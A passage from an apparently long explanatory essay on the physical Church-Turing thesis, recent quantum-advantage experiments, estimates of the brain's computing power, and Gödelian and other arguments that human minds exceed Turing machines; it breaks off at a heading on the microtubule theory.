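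In 2019, Google's 53-qubit processor produced its samples in 200 seconds, and the company estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years. Other researchers reduced the classical time to days, then hours, then minutes. They didn't have to reproduce the ideal output exactly, because Google's processor was so noisy. *Quantum Advantage* (2026) explains that if the processor's fidelity (how closely its output matches the ideal) is only 0.1%, a classical computer can match it with about a thousandth of the work needed to reproduce the ideal output.

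Later experiments have held up better. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, lists experiments with 70 and 83 superconducting qubits, and others with 56 and 98 trapped ions. The 2019 experiment is the only random-circuit experiment he knows of that a classical simulation has matched, although a 56-qubit one from 2021 seems to be within reach. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) reports a claim that one sampling task on China's Zuchongzhi 3.0 processor would take a supercomputer 6.4 billion years. For Jiuzhang 4.0, a Chinese machine that samples patterns of photons, the claimed figure is over 10^42 years. These figures depend on the best classical methods known at the time, so better methods could reduce them. Hangleiter notes that classical computers have simulated all but one recent photonic experiment.

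In September 2026, *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) described a 61-qubit experiment that took a million samples in 19 seconds on a machine available through the cloud. Starr (2026), in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*, reported that the same task could take a supercomputer a century. The experimenters are more cautious, warning that classical methods keep improving and that noise limits what any such experiment can establish.

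Another difficulty is that if no classical computer can simulate a circuit, nobody can directly check its output. On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced an experiment on 70 error-checked qubits meant to solve this. Most of its operations were ones that classical computers simulate easily, which let the team measure its accuracy. To make the task hard, they added 468 operations called T gates. Other researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities of all its samples on classical computers, which they could do because the qubits were arranged in a line. IBM's team then released a 64-qubit circuit arranged in a ring, with 314 T gates.

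Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, used eight graphics processors to match quantum sampling from this circuit and an earlier 70-qubit one. For the ring, they took 864 seconds, compared with IBM's 870, and could guarantee a fidelity of at least 0.908, compared with 0.349 for IBM's samples. The error checks had made the task easier to simulate because T gates could go only where they wouldn't disturb the checks. Just one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers, and T gates near the end add little to the computation needed for a classical simulation.

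The 70-qubit circuit had no T gates, and its difficulty came from the way IBM measured the qubits. Half of its output bits were equivalent to fair coin flips, so the classical program could choose those 35 bits at random and calculate the rest from 2^35 numbers, about 34 billion, instead of the 10^21 needed for all 70 qubits. But the memory this method needs still grows exponentially, from 256 gigabytes for 70 qubits to about a thousand times as much for 90. Qiu and colleagues therefore refuted two specific claims of quantum advantage without showing that classical computers can match quantum ones as such circuits grow.

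On the same day in July, IBM (2026) and the software company Algorithmiq announced a simulation of an irregular quantum material. They claimed that in the eight months since its release, no classical method had reliably matched it across the full range of conditions. Researchers at the Flatiron Institute and Boston University had already overturned a similar claim about disordered magnets. Some of their calculations ran on a laptop, according to *Scientists solve difficult quantum problem using ordinary computers* (The Brighter Side of News).

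*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* describes an experiment that avoids the problem of undiscovered classical methods. A 12-qubit machine performed a task that provably requires at least 62 bits of classical memory. This advantage is in memory, however, while the efficiency reading is about time.

No single experiment can refute the efficiency reading, because it concerns how the required resources grow as systems get larger. Errors also limit how far the current experiments can grow. If each operation has a 0.15% chance of error, a circuit of 1,000 operations runs without error about 22% of the time, but one of 10,000 does so only about three times in ten million. To maintain an advantage as circuits grow, engineers will need much better error correction. When Hangleiter informally asked scientists in the field whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, fewer than half thought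 so. He argues that it has been achieved, but agrees that nobody has yet shown an advantage that scales up and that others can fully verify.

### How well supported each thesis is

The modest thesis has the best support. Every computer anyone has built is consistent with it, and the proposed exceptions need black holes, unlimited matter or infinite precision.

The bold thesis is a good working assumption about known physics, as long as the Turing machine can flip coins to imitate random processes. Nobody can prove it without a complete theory of physics, and Copeland and Shagrir consider it an open empirical question. To refute it, someone would have to find a real process that no program can approximate. The wave equation shows that such a process could obey ordinary laws.

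The super-bold thesis is false if the universe can supply unlimited memory, because someone could then build a universal Turing machine, and no algorithm can decide for every input whether such a machine will ever halt. If memory is limited, the thesis may still be true. Simulating a brain for a few decades doesn't require the thesis to be true, because it involves no questions about an endless future.

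The classical version of the efficiency reading is probably false, mainly because of Shor's algorithm and the steady improvement of quantum hardware. The quantum version fits the evidence better, though it remains unproved. The classical version may still be accurate enough for brains, depending on whether they use quantum effects in their computations.

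## What the strong physical thesis would imply for AI

The simplest argument from physics to AI assumes that the brain is a finite physical system and that the strong physical Church-Turing thesis is true on its computability reading, which lets a simulation take any amount of time. If both are true, some program can reproduce, to any desired accuracy, what a brain does.

A reader's comment under *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, a blog post by the mathematician Richard Elwes, gives reasons why a simulation of a person's brain can't be exact. Physics describes the brain with continuous quantities, small random fluctuations probably grow until they affect behaviour, and the brain constantly exchanges signals with a body and the outside world. A simulation would therefore soon diverge from the person, and might order tea on a morning when she orders coffee. This doesn't matter for AI if the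 simulation does things she could just as well have done. The simulation could also use cameras and a keyboard instead of a simulated world.

Elwes sees three options for anyone who denies that the mind is computable, and thinks all three are less likely than a computable mind. The mind could have a non-physical ingredient, which contradicts the premise that the brain is all there is to explain. It could be a hypercomputer, which contradicts the thesis. Or it could depend on genuine randomness, but this is a weak obstacle because a program can use pseudorandom numbers, which look random although a fixed rule generates them. *The Unexplained Intellect* argues that this substitution does not reduce computational power.

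The computability reading guarantees only that a program exists, even if it is too large to build or too slow to use. Suppose a program only has to hold typed conversations of up to 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space. A table with a sensible reply to every possible conversation would have about 10^1431 rows. A Turing machine could use this table because it is finite, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms to store it in. On this reading, a brain might also do in one second what would take any computer longer than the age of the universe, so there could still be an intractability ceiling below the human level.

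In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI can't match human intelligence, because nobody has given a generally accepted proof that any part of cognition is uncomputable. He sets aside physical limitations, so his conclusion is compatible with a physical limit that keeps AI below human intelligence.

### Adding a limit on cost

The efficiency reading adds that the simulation is at most polynomially slower than the process. Suppose people can solve a type of problem in time that grows with the square of the problem's size, and simulating a brain takes the cube of the number of steps the brain takes. The computer's time then grows with the sixth power of the problem's size, which may be slow but is still polynomial.

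Therefore, no problem can be tractable for brains but intractable for computers. If brains can't handle a cognitive problem as it grows, a machine that also fails is no worse than a person.

The argument doesn't require anyone to know how people plan well. If they do so only because everyday plans have some helpful structure, a simulated brain will exploit that structure too, and it will fail on the same contrived cases that people do.

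Of the four claims in the opening section, the thesis contradicts only the most radical one, that brains do something no Turing machine can do. But the thesis can't be used as independent evidence against Penrose, who rejects it because he accepts that claim.

The strong physical thesis does not rule out the other claims. Minds may still face intractable problems, although these give brains no advantage over machines. A human-level program may still be too hard to find, and AI may still be unable to go far beyond people, because brains are evidence only of what brains can do.

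### Cost, data and timing

A polynomial number of operations can still be enormous. If a brain performs 10^15 basic operations per second and simulating each second takes the cube of that number, one second of thought takes 10^45 operations to simulate. A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 3 × 10^19 years, over two billion times the age of the universe.

The efficiency reading also describes only how the computing resources needed for a simulation grow with the size of the system being simulated. Human brains are all roughly the same size, so it doesn't determine how many resources simulating one would take.

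Copying a brain also requires data about its state. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an estimate that each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, stores at least 4.7 bits. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that is roughly 60 to 600 terabytes. This much data is easy to store but hard to measure. According to Carlsmith, neuroscientists can't record from all the synapses of even a single neuron at once. They have had a wiring map of the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

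Someone who doesn't know which details of a brain matter has to copy all of them, and even complete data may not show which ones matter. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated microprocessor that they could observe and manipulate as much as they liked. They found interesting patterns but didn't learn how the chip processes information. Fitting a brain model to measurements also takes computation, which the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) leaves out of its estimates of what it takes to run the model.

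Neither reading implies anything about when engineers will succeed. A simulation could be affordable for decades before anyone knew how to write it.

### How much computation a brain needs

Carlsmith wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations on decimal-like numbers that a machine performs per second. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. The minimum might be much lower than his estimate, because the brain may not do tasks in the most efficient way.

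His main method starts from the number of signals that cross synapses each second, which is between 10^13 and 10^15. If each signal needs one operation, the brain needs 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Allowing up to 100 operations per signal, to cover learning and the processing inside neurons, raises the upper end to 10^17.

Another method starts with a part of the brain that engineers think they can imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes about 10^9 calculations per second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^12 to 10^15. But neural networks that predict the firing of real retinal cells need far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10^16 to 10^20. The two ranges differ partly because Moravec wanted to reproduce what the retina achieves, while the networks reproduce its individual signals.

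The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computation needed to match it. Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics applied to computing, implies that erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this, although turning a limit on bit erasures into a limit on arithmetic operations requires a further argument.

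Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He stresses that he isn't a neuroscientist, that the field has no consensus, and that the experts he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much biological detail matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the random behaviour of individual molecules in a brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s, which no foreseeable computer could supply. One reason to expect that much less is enough is that counting what every transistor does greatly overestimates how much useful arithmetic a chip performs. Counting events in neurons may overestimate the brain's useful computation in the same way.

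Later estimates have mostly stayed near Carlsmith's range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises it to about 3 × 10^16 on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, about 9 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18. It assumes that a computer updates all 86 billion neurons 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, with 1,000 to 10,000 operations each time. The agreement among the lower figures is weak evidence for them, because two of them start from Carlsmith's number.

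When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, Nvidia's V100, a $10,000 chip, performed about 10^14 FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku, a billion-dollar supercomputer, performed about 4 × 10^17. Nvidia's H100, released two years later, performs about 10^15 in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. The American supercomputer El Capitan performs nearly 2 × 10^18 at much higher precision. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a single widely sold chip can already do enough arithmetic.

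A single V100 can't hold enough data, however. By Carlsmith's rough calculation, storing one number for every synapse would take the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

These figures also cover only the computation needed to run a finished program. Training can take vastly more. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train.

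### Growing up and evolving

The processes that produce minds are physical too, so the same reasoning applies to finding the program. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in that time. That is a tenth of the 10^25 that *GATE* gives for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, a newborn's brain is a learner that reaches human-level ability with a feasible amount of computation and one person's experience. This is another reason to doubt that the Ingenia theorem applies to human behaviour.

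But a newborn's genes give it a brain that is already good at learning what people need to learn, and engineers don't know how to write down an equivalent starting point. Evolution produced one, and on the efficiency reading a computer could repeat evolution's search with at most polynomial overhead.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how much computation this would take. They count neurons, since testing whether an evolved brain works means running it. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and if each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, together they have 10^24. Adding other animals brings the total to perhaps 10^25. To simulate a billion years of their activity within one year, a computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. (The inputs they list give 10^34 at the low end, but this doesn't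 change their conclusion.) Even at the 10^31 estimate, the supercomputer El Capitan would need about five trillion years to run the simulation.

Engineers could skip much of this work. A lot of natural selection acts on things like resistance to parasites, the same lethal mutations keep recurring, and selection often favours a smaller brain because it uses less energy. Shulman and Bostrom say that a better-designed search might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. Their figures also leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and environments, which would raise the total. They conclude that rerunning evolution is probably not a practical route to AI.

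### Whether evolution was lucky

The calculation also assumes that one planet was enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Any observers who evolved would still find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, however unlikely that was, so we may learn little about the odds from our own existence.

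How much we can learn from it depends on a dispute about probability. Suppose a coin toss determines whether 10 people exist (heads) or 1,000 (tails), each alone in a room. One of them wonders how the coin landed. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. Since everyone in either group finds herself in a room, being in one is no evidence about the coin, and the odds remain even. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence also favours possibilities with more observers, so she should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads.

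The Self-Indication Assumption makes it overwhelmingly more likely that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce vastly more observers like us. This conclusion about biology is suspicious because it requires so little biological evidence. By the same rule, anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. If we rely on self-sampling instead, we need evidence that would differ between lucky and unlucky planets.

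Some of this evidence comes from animals outside our own lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants on other separate branches. We would find intelligence in our own lineage however unlikely it was to evolve, so finding it in octopuses too suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals isn't extraordinarily hard. It is weaker evidence about getting from there to human intelligence, since an octopus's way of thinking might not scale up. The shared ancestor could also have inherited some rare advantage, such as neurons.

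The timing of evolution provides further evidence. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than the period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. People appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable period. If intelligence required seven hard steps, about 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that ever produced it would do so this early. With 20 hard steps, about 1% would. So there were probably only a few hard steps, although each could have been arbitrarily unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably no more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

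The physicist Brandon Carter had used the same late arrival to argue that intelligence is rare, because if it evolved easily, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. Both conclusions can be right. Evolution may have needed great luck to produce life or complex cells, which engineers don't have to recreate, but much less luck to produce intelligence once animals had brains.

### If brains use quantum effects

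Quantum computing probably makes the efficiency reading false for classical computers. Sevilla Molina (2016), in *Strong Church Turing thesis*, points out that if minds take advantage of quantum effects, simulating one in a reasonable time might require a quantum computer. He suspects that they don't. If they did, classical AI could remain below human level on tasks where the brain's quantum speed-up mattered, though a classical program might do some of those tasks in another way.

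Quantum computers could remove the limit. On the quantum version of the efficiency reading, they can simulate even a quantum brain with at most polynomial overhead, although human-level AI might require larger and more reliable machines than today's. If the brain relied on physics that even a quantum computer couldn't simulate efficiently, engineers would have to build devices that used the same physics.

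## Arguments that the brain exceeds Turing machines

Some researchers claim that the brain does something no Turing machine can do, however long it runs. Copeland takes no side in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, and argues only that nothing we know rules out such a brain. He models it as an oracle machine, which Turing described in 1939. This is a Turing machine with an extra component, the oracle, that answers in one step questions no Turing machine can answer, such as whether any given program ever stops. Turing left open how an oracle would work. Copeland points out that it needn't be intelligent, because a simple physical mechanism might be enough, and the brain might contain one.

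For people to outdo every Turing machine in this way, four conditions must all hold:

1. Physics contains processes that no Turing machine can simulate.
2. The brain harnesses at least one of them.
3. The effect survives the noise in living tissue.
4. People's behaviour depends on it, so that no program could match their abilities without it.

Even then, engineers might be able to build the same process into a machine. A ceiling on AI therefore requires a further condition:

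5. No artefact could use the process.

Copeland doesn't claim that any of these conditions holds. Nobody knows of a process in nature that is definitely uncomputable, as *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) notes.

One might object that a brain with a limited lifespan and a limited number of distinguishable states can't exceed a Turing machine, since a large enough table could list everything the brain would ever do. Copeland accepts that such a table would exist. But there might be no way to fill it in except by watching the brain, and the best explanation of the brain's behaviour might still be that it computes a function that no Turing machine can compute.

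### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that people exceed machines comes from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that this proof exists, which is the opposite of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore can't prove G(F), which means that G(F) is true.

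In 1961 Lucas used this to argue that minds aren't machines. In outline, his argument is:

1. Suppose some machine can establish exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can.
2. Every machine is a concrete version of a formal system, so this one corresponds to some system F.
3. If F is consistent, it can't prove G(F).
4. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
5. She can therefore do something the machine can't, and the same reasoning applies to any other machine.

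The argument is weakest where it claims she can see that G(F) is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F can prove this conditional too. To know something F can't prove, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But a system that captured all her reasoning might be as complex as her brain, and nobody can tell by inspecting a network's trillion connection strengths that it will never contradict itself. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that she can conclude at most that if she is a machine, she can't know which one.

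Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. He held that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical questions that people can never settle. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he believed that human thought was superior, but he allowed that the brain might be a Turing machine that doesn't fully understand its own working. The same choice remains when we account for mathematicians making mistakes and correcting them. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* extends Gödel's result to systems that can withdraw earlier statements, as long as they eventually settle on an answer. If the mind is computable in this sense, human reason still has an absolute limit. This limit seems easy to accept, because nobody has any evidence that people can answer every mathematical question.

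Penrose developed Lucas's argument in several books. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes his main conclusion in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), that mathematicians don't rely on a method they could know to be sound. A method is sound if everything it proves is true. Chalmers agrees with Penrose's conclusion but thinks it doesn't threaten AI, because people could be running a sound program without being able to tell that it is sound.

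Penrose answers that if mathematicians rely on a formal system's axioms and rules, they should be able to see that each axiom is true and each rule valid. Chalmers replies that a simulated brain or a neural network has no list of axioms to inspect. One can construct a formal system that gives the same results, but its rules may be as complicated as the network.

### Penrose's revised argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Suppose a mathematician considers the hypothesis "I am F", meaning that F captures every method of proof she can use. She trusts her own methods, so on this hypothesis F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too. Its Gödel sentence G(F′) must therefore be true, and F′ can't prove it. But she has derived G(F′) from "I am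 F" by her own methods, and F′ should be able to prove anything she can derive that way. The hypothesis must therefore be false, and the same reasoning rules out every other system.

Chalmers found none of the obvious flaws of earlier versions in this argument, but he rejects its assumption that she can be certain of her own soundness. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he shows that this certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a computer. Let G now be a sentence equivalent to "I will never be certain of G". If she became certain of G, she would know that she was certain of it, which would contradict G. She can work this out, so if she is certain that she never contradicts herself, she concludes that she will never be certain of G. But this conclusion is equivalent to G, so she has become certain of G and contradicted herself. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound,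 but we can't be certain of it.

In his reply, Penrose (1996) restricts the argument to sentences stating that a particular program never stops. He imagines a thinker who asserts every true sentence of this kind and no false ones. She can believe in her own reliability without contradiction, because "I will never be certain of G" isn't such a sentence for her. No program can generate all her assertions, so her never becoming certain of G isn't equivalent to some program never stopping.

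This defence works only for a thinker who already exceeds Turing machines. If she is a program, a second program can search for G among everything she will ever assert, and "I will never be certain of G" is equivalent to "this search never stops". So the contradiction returns, even with Penrose's restriction. Penrose would infer that she isn't a program, but one can equally infer that she was wrong to be certain of her own reliability.

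Penrose argues that mathematicians must trust their methods, because a proof is meant to produce belief. But people can trust each proof they check without being certain that all their methods together are consistent. Gottlob Frege built a system for deriving arithmetic from logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it contained a contradiction.

According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), critics disagree about where Lucas's and Penrose's arguments go wrong. The logician Peter Koellner, for example, argues that Penrose's version probably has unresolvable logical problems even if we grant that people are sound.

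If the Gödelian argument worked, it would support the first four conditions together. It starts from something people supposedly do and infers that the brain must use uncomputable physics. But Penrose's mathematician is idealised and can use every humanly possible method of proof. Real mathematicians prove a finite number of theorems in their lives, and a program can print any finite list of theorems.

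The argument also gives no reason to think that an artefact couldn't use the same physics. Penrose suggests that the relevant process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, describes Penrose as holding that nobody can construct an artificial mind without new physics, which leaves open whether someone could do so with it.

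### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that some neural networks can compute more than any Turing machine if their weights (connection strengths) are exact real numbers. A weight can then work as an oracle. For example, its nth binary digit can be 1 if the nth program in a list of all programs stops and 0 if it doesn't. The network can read the digits by repeated doubling. Doubling 0.1011 gives 1.011, so the first digit is 1. Removing the whole part and doubling again gives 0.11, so the second digit is 0.

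But each doubling also doubles any error. If noise changes the weight by one part in ten billion, the error reaches 0.86 after 33 doublings, and further digits are meaningless. A programmer could write those 33 digits into an ordinary program. Making the noise a thousand times smaller would reveal only about ten more digits.

Chalmers argued more generally in a 1996 book that background noise limits how precisely any process can depend on a quantity, so a simulation with slightly more precision does as well as the process reliably can. Copeland replies that Siegelmann and Sontag also analysed networks with limited precision and found that they still exceed Turing machines. He adds that noise might have no fixed lower limit. Then, even if some program could simulate the system at each level of noise, there might be no general procedure for finding those programs, and so no single program that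 works at every level.

Neither reply seems to show that the brain exceeds Turing machines. In Siegelmann and Sontag's analysis, the precision required is finite at any moment but grows with the length of the computation. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen later proved that even a tiny amount of persistent noise can reduce such networks to the power of a machine with a fixed, finite memory. Brains are warm, so random molecular motion never falls towards zero. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits, which is enough to distinguish only about 26 strengths.

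Copeland's own example of a machine that no Turing machine can even approximate has the same weakness. The machine compares two electric charges and prints 1 if they are exactly equal and 0 if they are not. A Turing machine that received the two values digit by digit would eventually detect any difference, but if the values were equal, it would keep comparing digits forever. Copeland offers this only as an idealised example. With any noise, a real device would treat two slightly different charges as equal.

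The argument from exact weights therefore assumes that physics contains usable uncomputable quantities and that the brain uses them. It fails because the effect wouldn't survive noise. Even if precise analogue parts did give an advantage, engineers could try to build better ones than neurons.

### Randomness

Randomness is a better candidate for an uncomputable process that survives noise, because it is itself a kind of noise. As the section on physics explained, an endless sequence of truly random digits would almost certainly be uncomputable. Chance events in neurons may also affect what people do.

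However, a random source doesn't let a machine compute any function that a Turing machine can't, if a function must have one fixed correct answer for each input. Suppose a program that flips fair coins answers every question correctly with a probability of at least two-thirds. A Turing machine without coins can find the same answers by running the program on every possible sequence of flips, starting with the shortest, and tracking how much of the total probability has led to each answer. Eventually more than half will have led to a single answer, which must be the correct one. This may take exponentially longer than flipping coins.

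An unfair coin could do more than a fair one if its probability of landing heads were an uncomputable number with useful digits. But finding the 20th binary digit from the frequency of heads would take roughly a trillion flips, and a neuron firing ten times a second for 80 years would fire only about 25 billion times. Someone would also have to explain why that probability contained useful answers.

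Randomness can still be useful. In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can predict a truly random player, but anyone who knew a pseudorandom player's formula and starting value could beat it every time. Engineers can give a computer the same advantage by attaching a source of physical noise, and many processors already include one. Randomness therefore doesn't establish a limit on AI, because a machine could match any ability that people get from it.

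### Systems that never stop changing

The standard Turing machine receives its whole input at the start, works alone and stops with an answer. People receive information continually, change the world they are responding to and learn as they go. The computer scientists Jiří Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen have proved that systems that interact endlessly and change their own make-up as they run can surpass classical Turing machines.

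The extra power comes from the changes. For example, a computer's owner might upgrade it every year, with the nth upgrade adding a table that shows which programs of up to n symbols eventually stop. Each table is finite, so the machine is an ordinary computer in any given year. But no fixed program could reproduce its behaviour over all time, because no program can generate the whole series of tables, and the owner would have to get them from an uncomputable source. If the upgrades follow a computable rule, a single Turing machine that receives the same inputs can carry them out itself.

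"More than a Turing machine" can also have a weaker meaning, that a system has features the standard model leaves out. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind...*, list seven such features, including interaction, processes that run forever, real-time operation and true randomness. They argue that these features let a system represent and do things that the standard model can't describe, much as houses have properties that bricks lack. But they also state that none of the seven changes which functions the system can compute. In this weaker sense, an operating system and a robot that learns from its surroundings both already go beyond a Turing machine.

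Wiedermann has also used the theory to argue against superintelligence. He places an upper bound on human-level intelligence at a class of problems that includes deciding whether there is any input on which a given program runs for ever. Since extra computing can't solve such problems in general, he argues that exponential growth in computing can't take machines beyond the human level. But an upper bound on human intelligence doesn't show that people come near it. Researchers didn't determine which Turing machines with five states and two symbols stop when started on a blank tape until 2024, and they relied heavily on computers.

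This line of work describes what uncomputable changes would make possible, but it gives no evidence that the brain undergoes such changes. Developers can update AI systems and connect them to the world too.

### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that nobody can build human-level AI because nobody can model the brain mathematically. They define complex systems by seven features, including parts that come and go, a shifting boundary with the surroundings, energy flowing in from outside, and small differences that grow into large ones. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, separates two arguments in the book. Both assume that no computer can model such systems accurately enough to predict or engineer them reliably.

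One argument is that brains aren't computers because people manage in a world full of complex systems, such as weather, markets and other people. If brains were computers, the argument goes, they could do so only by modelling these systems accurately, which is impossible.

Simon replies that this argument relies on two meanings of "cope". If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models could, people don't cope. They can't predict whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If coping means getting by in this way, a computer can also do it, using rules of thumb.

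The other argument is that brains are complex systems, so no computer can emulate one. Simon accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can predict every choice a particular person will make. But forecasters can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes typically do, even though they can't predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit. Simon argues that human-level AI similarly requires only a mind of the right kind, so it doesn't have to copy any particular person's mind. He compares such an AI to the drum machines of the 1980s, which made music even though they couldn't reproduce the subtle timing of human drummers.

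Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, examines what Landgrebe and Smith mean by "impossible". They say they mean mathematically impossible, as a program that solves the halting problem is. But most of their evidence is that no known type of mathematics can model complex systems, and they don't prove that no other type could. Landgrebe and Smith object that new methods would require a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled out such an advance. Rapaport answers that nobody before calculus could have imagined it either. He also quotes a textbook that Landgrebe and Smith cite, which describes complex systems as "algorithmic".

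Rapaport also doubts that human-level AI needs perfect models. People act on partial knowledge, and they can act only because they ignore most of what is happening. A self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical guarantee of safety to cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Engineers have built steam engines that they couldn't fully analyse.

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith claimed that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already did this, although he distinguishes processing language from understanding it.

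These arguments don't identify any physical process that a Turing machine can't simulate. A process can be hard to predict and still be computable, as the weather is. Simon notes that some questions about complex systems are undecidable, but it isn't clear that building an intelligent machine requires answering them.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no artefact could match the brain, which most of the other arguments do not try to show. They say that people cope through continuous physical interaction with their surroundings rather than through computation, but machines can interact in this way too. A standard example is the Watt governor, a machine that controls a steam engine's speed without calculating anything. When the engine runs too fast, the governor's spinning weights swing outwards and close the engine's valve.

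### Solving NP-complete problems quickly

Eric Holloway's *An Alternative to the Tractable Cognition Thesis*, published in Mind Matters, proposes an "Intractable Cognition Thesis", which holds that the human mind solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. This speed alone would contradict only the efficiency reading of the strong physical Church-Turing thesis. But Holloway thinks the mind achieves it by creating information, which he believes no computable process can do.

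Holloway starts from everyday tasks such as planning routes and schedules, which are NP-complete in general. He accepts that people may solve each case with a fast method. But they may use different methods for different cases, and finding the right method for an arbitrary problem is undecidable. People must therefore already have a great deal of information about which methods suit which problems. Holloway argues that evolution couldn't have supplied this information, because evolution is a computable process and can't generate more of it than it already contains. He concludes that the mind creates the information and that this ability comes from outside nature, ultimately from God. He defends this last step with a principle he calls "Holloway's chainsaw", which favours the most powerful explanation over the simplest.

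The argument rests on the same mistaken assumption as the proof about learning, that people must handle every possible case. No method can find an algorithm for every problem, but people need methods only for the problems they meet, and they can learn those methods from experience or from each other. Evolution also doesn't have to create information from nothing, because genes come to reflect facts about an environment as natural selection keeps the variants that work in it.

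Holloway also concedes that people can't easily find optimal solutions to NP-complete problems, if they can solve them at all, and have to settle for compromises when the problems get large. This is what we would expect if the mind had no special power to solve them. Because he looks for the source of this power outside nature, he doesn't try to show that physics contains an uncomputable process or that the brain uses one. If he were right, no machine built only from physical parts could have this power, but people should be able to solve large travelling salesman problems exactly and quickly.

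## Experiments on brains and on people solving hard problems

Experimenters can test both Penrose's and Holloway's claims. Penrose's requires some quantum process in the brain to last long enough to affect neurons, and Holloway's implies that people should solve NP-complete problems quickly and exactly.

### The microtubule theory

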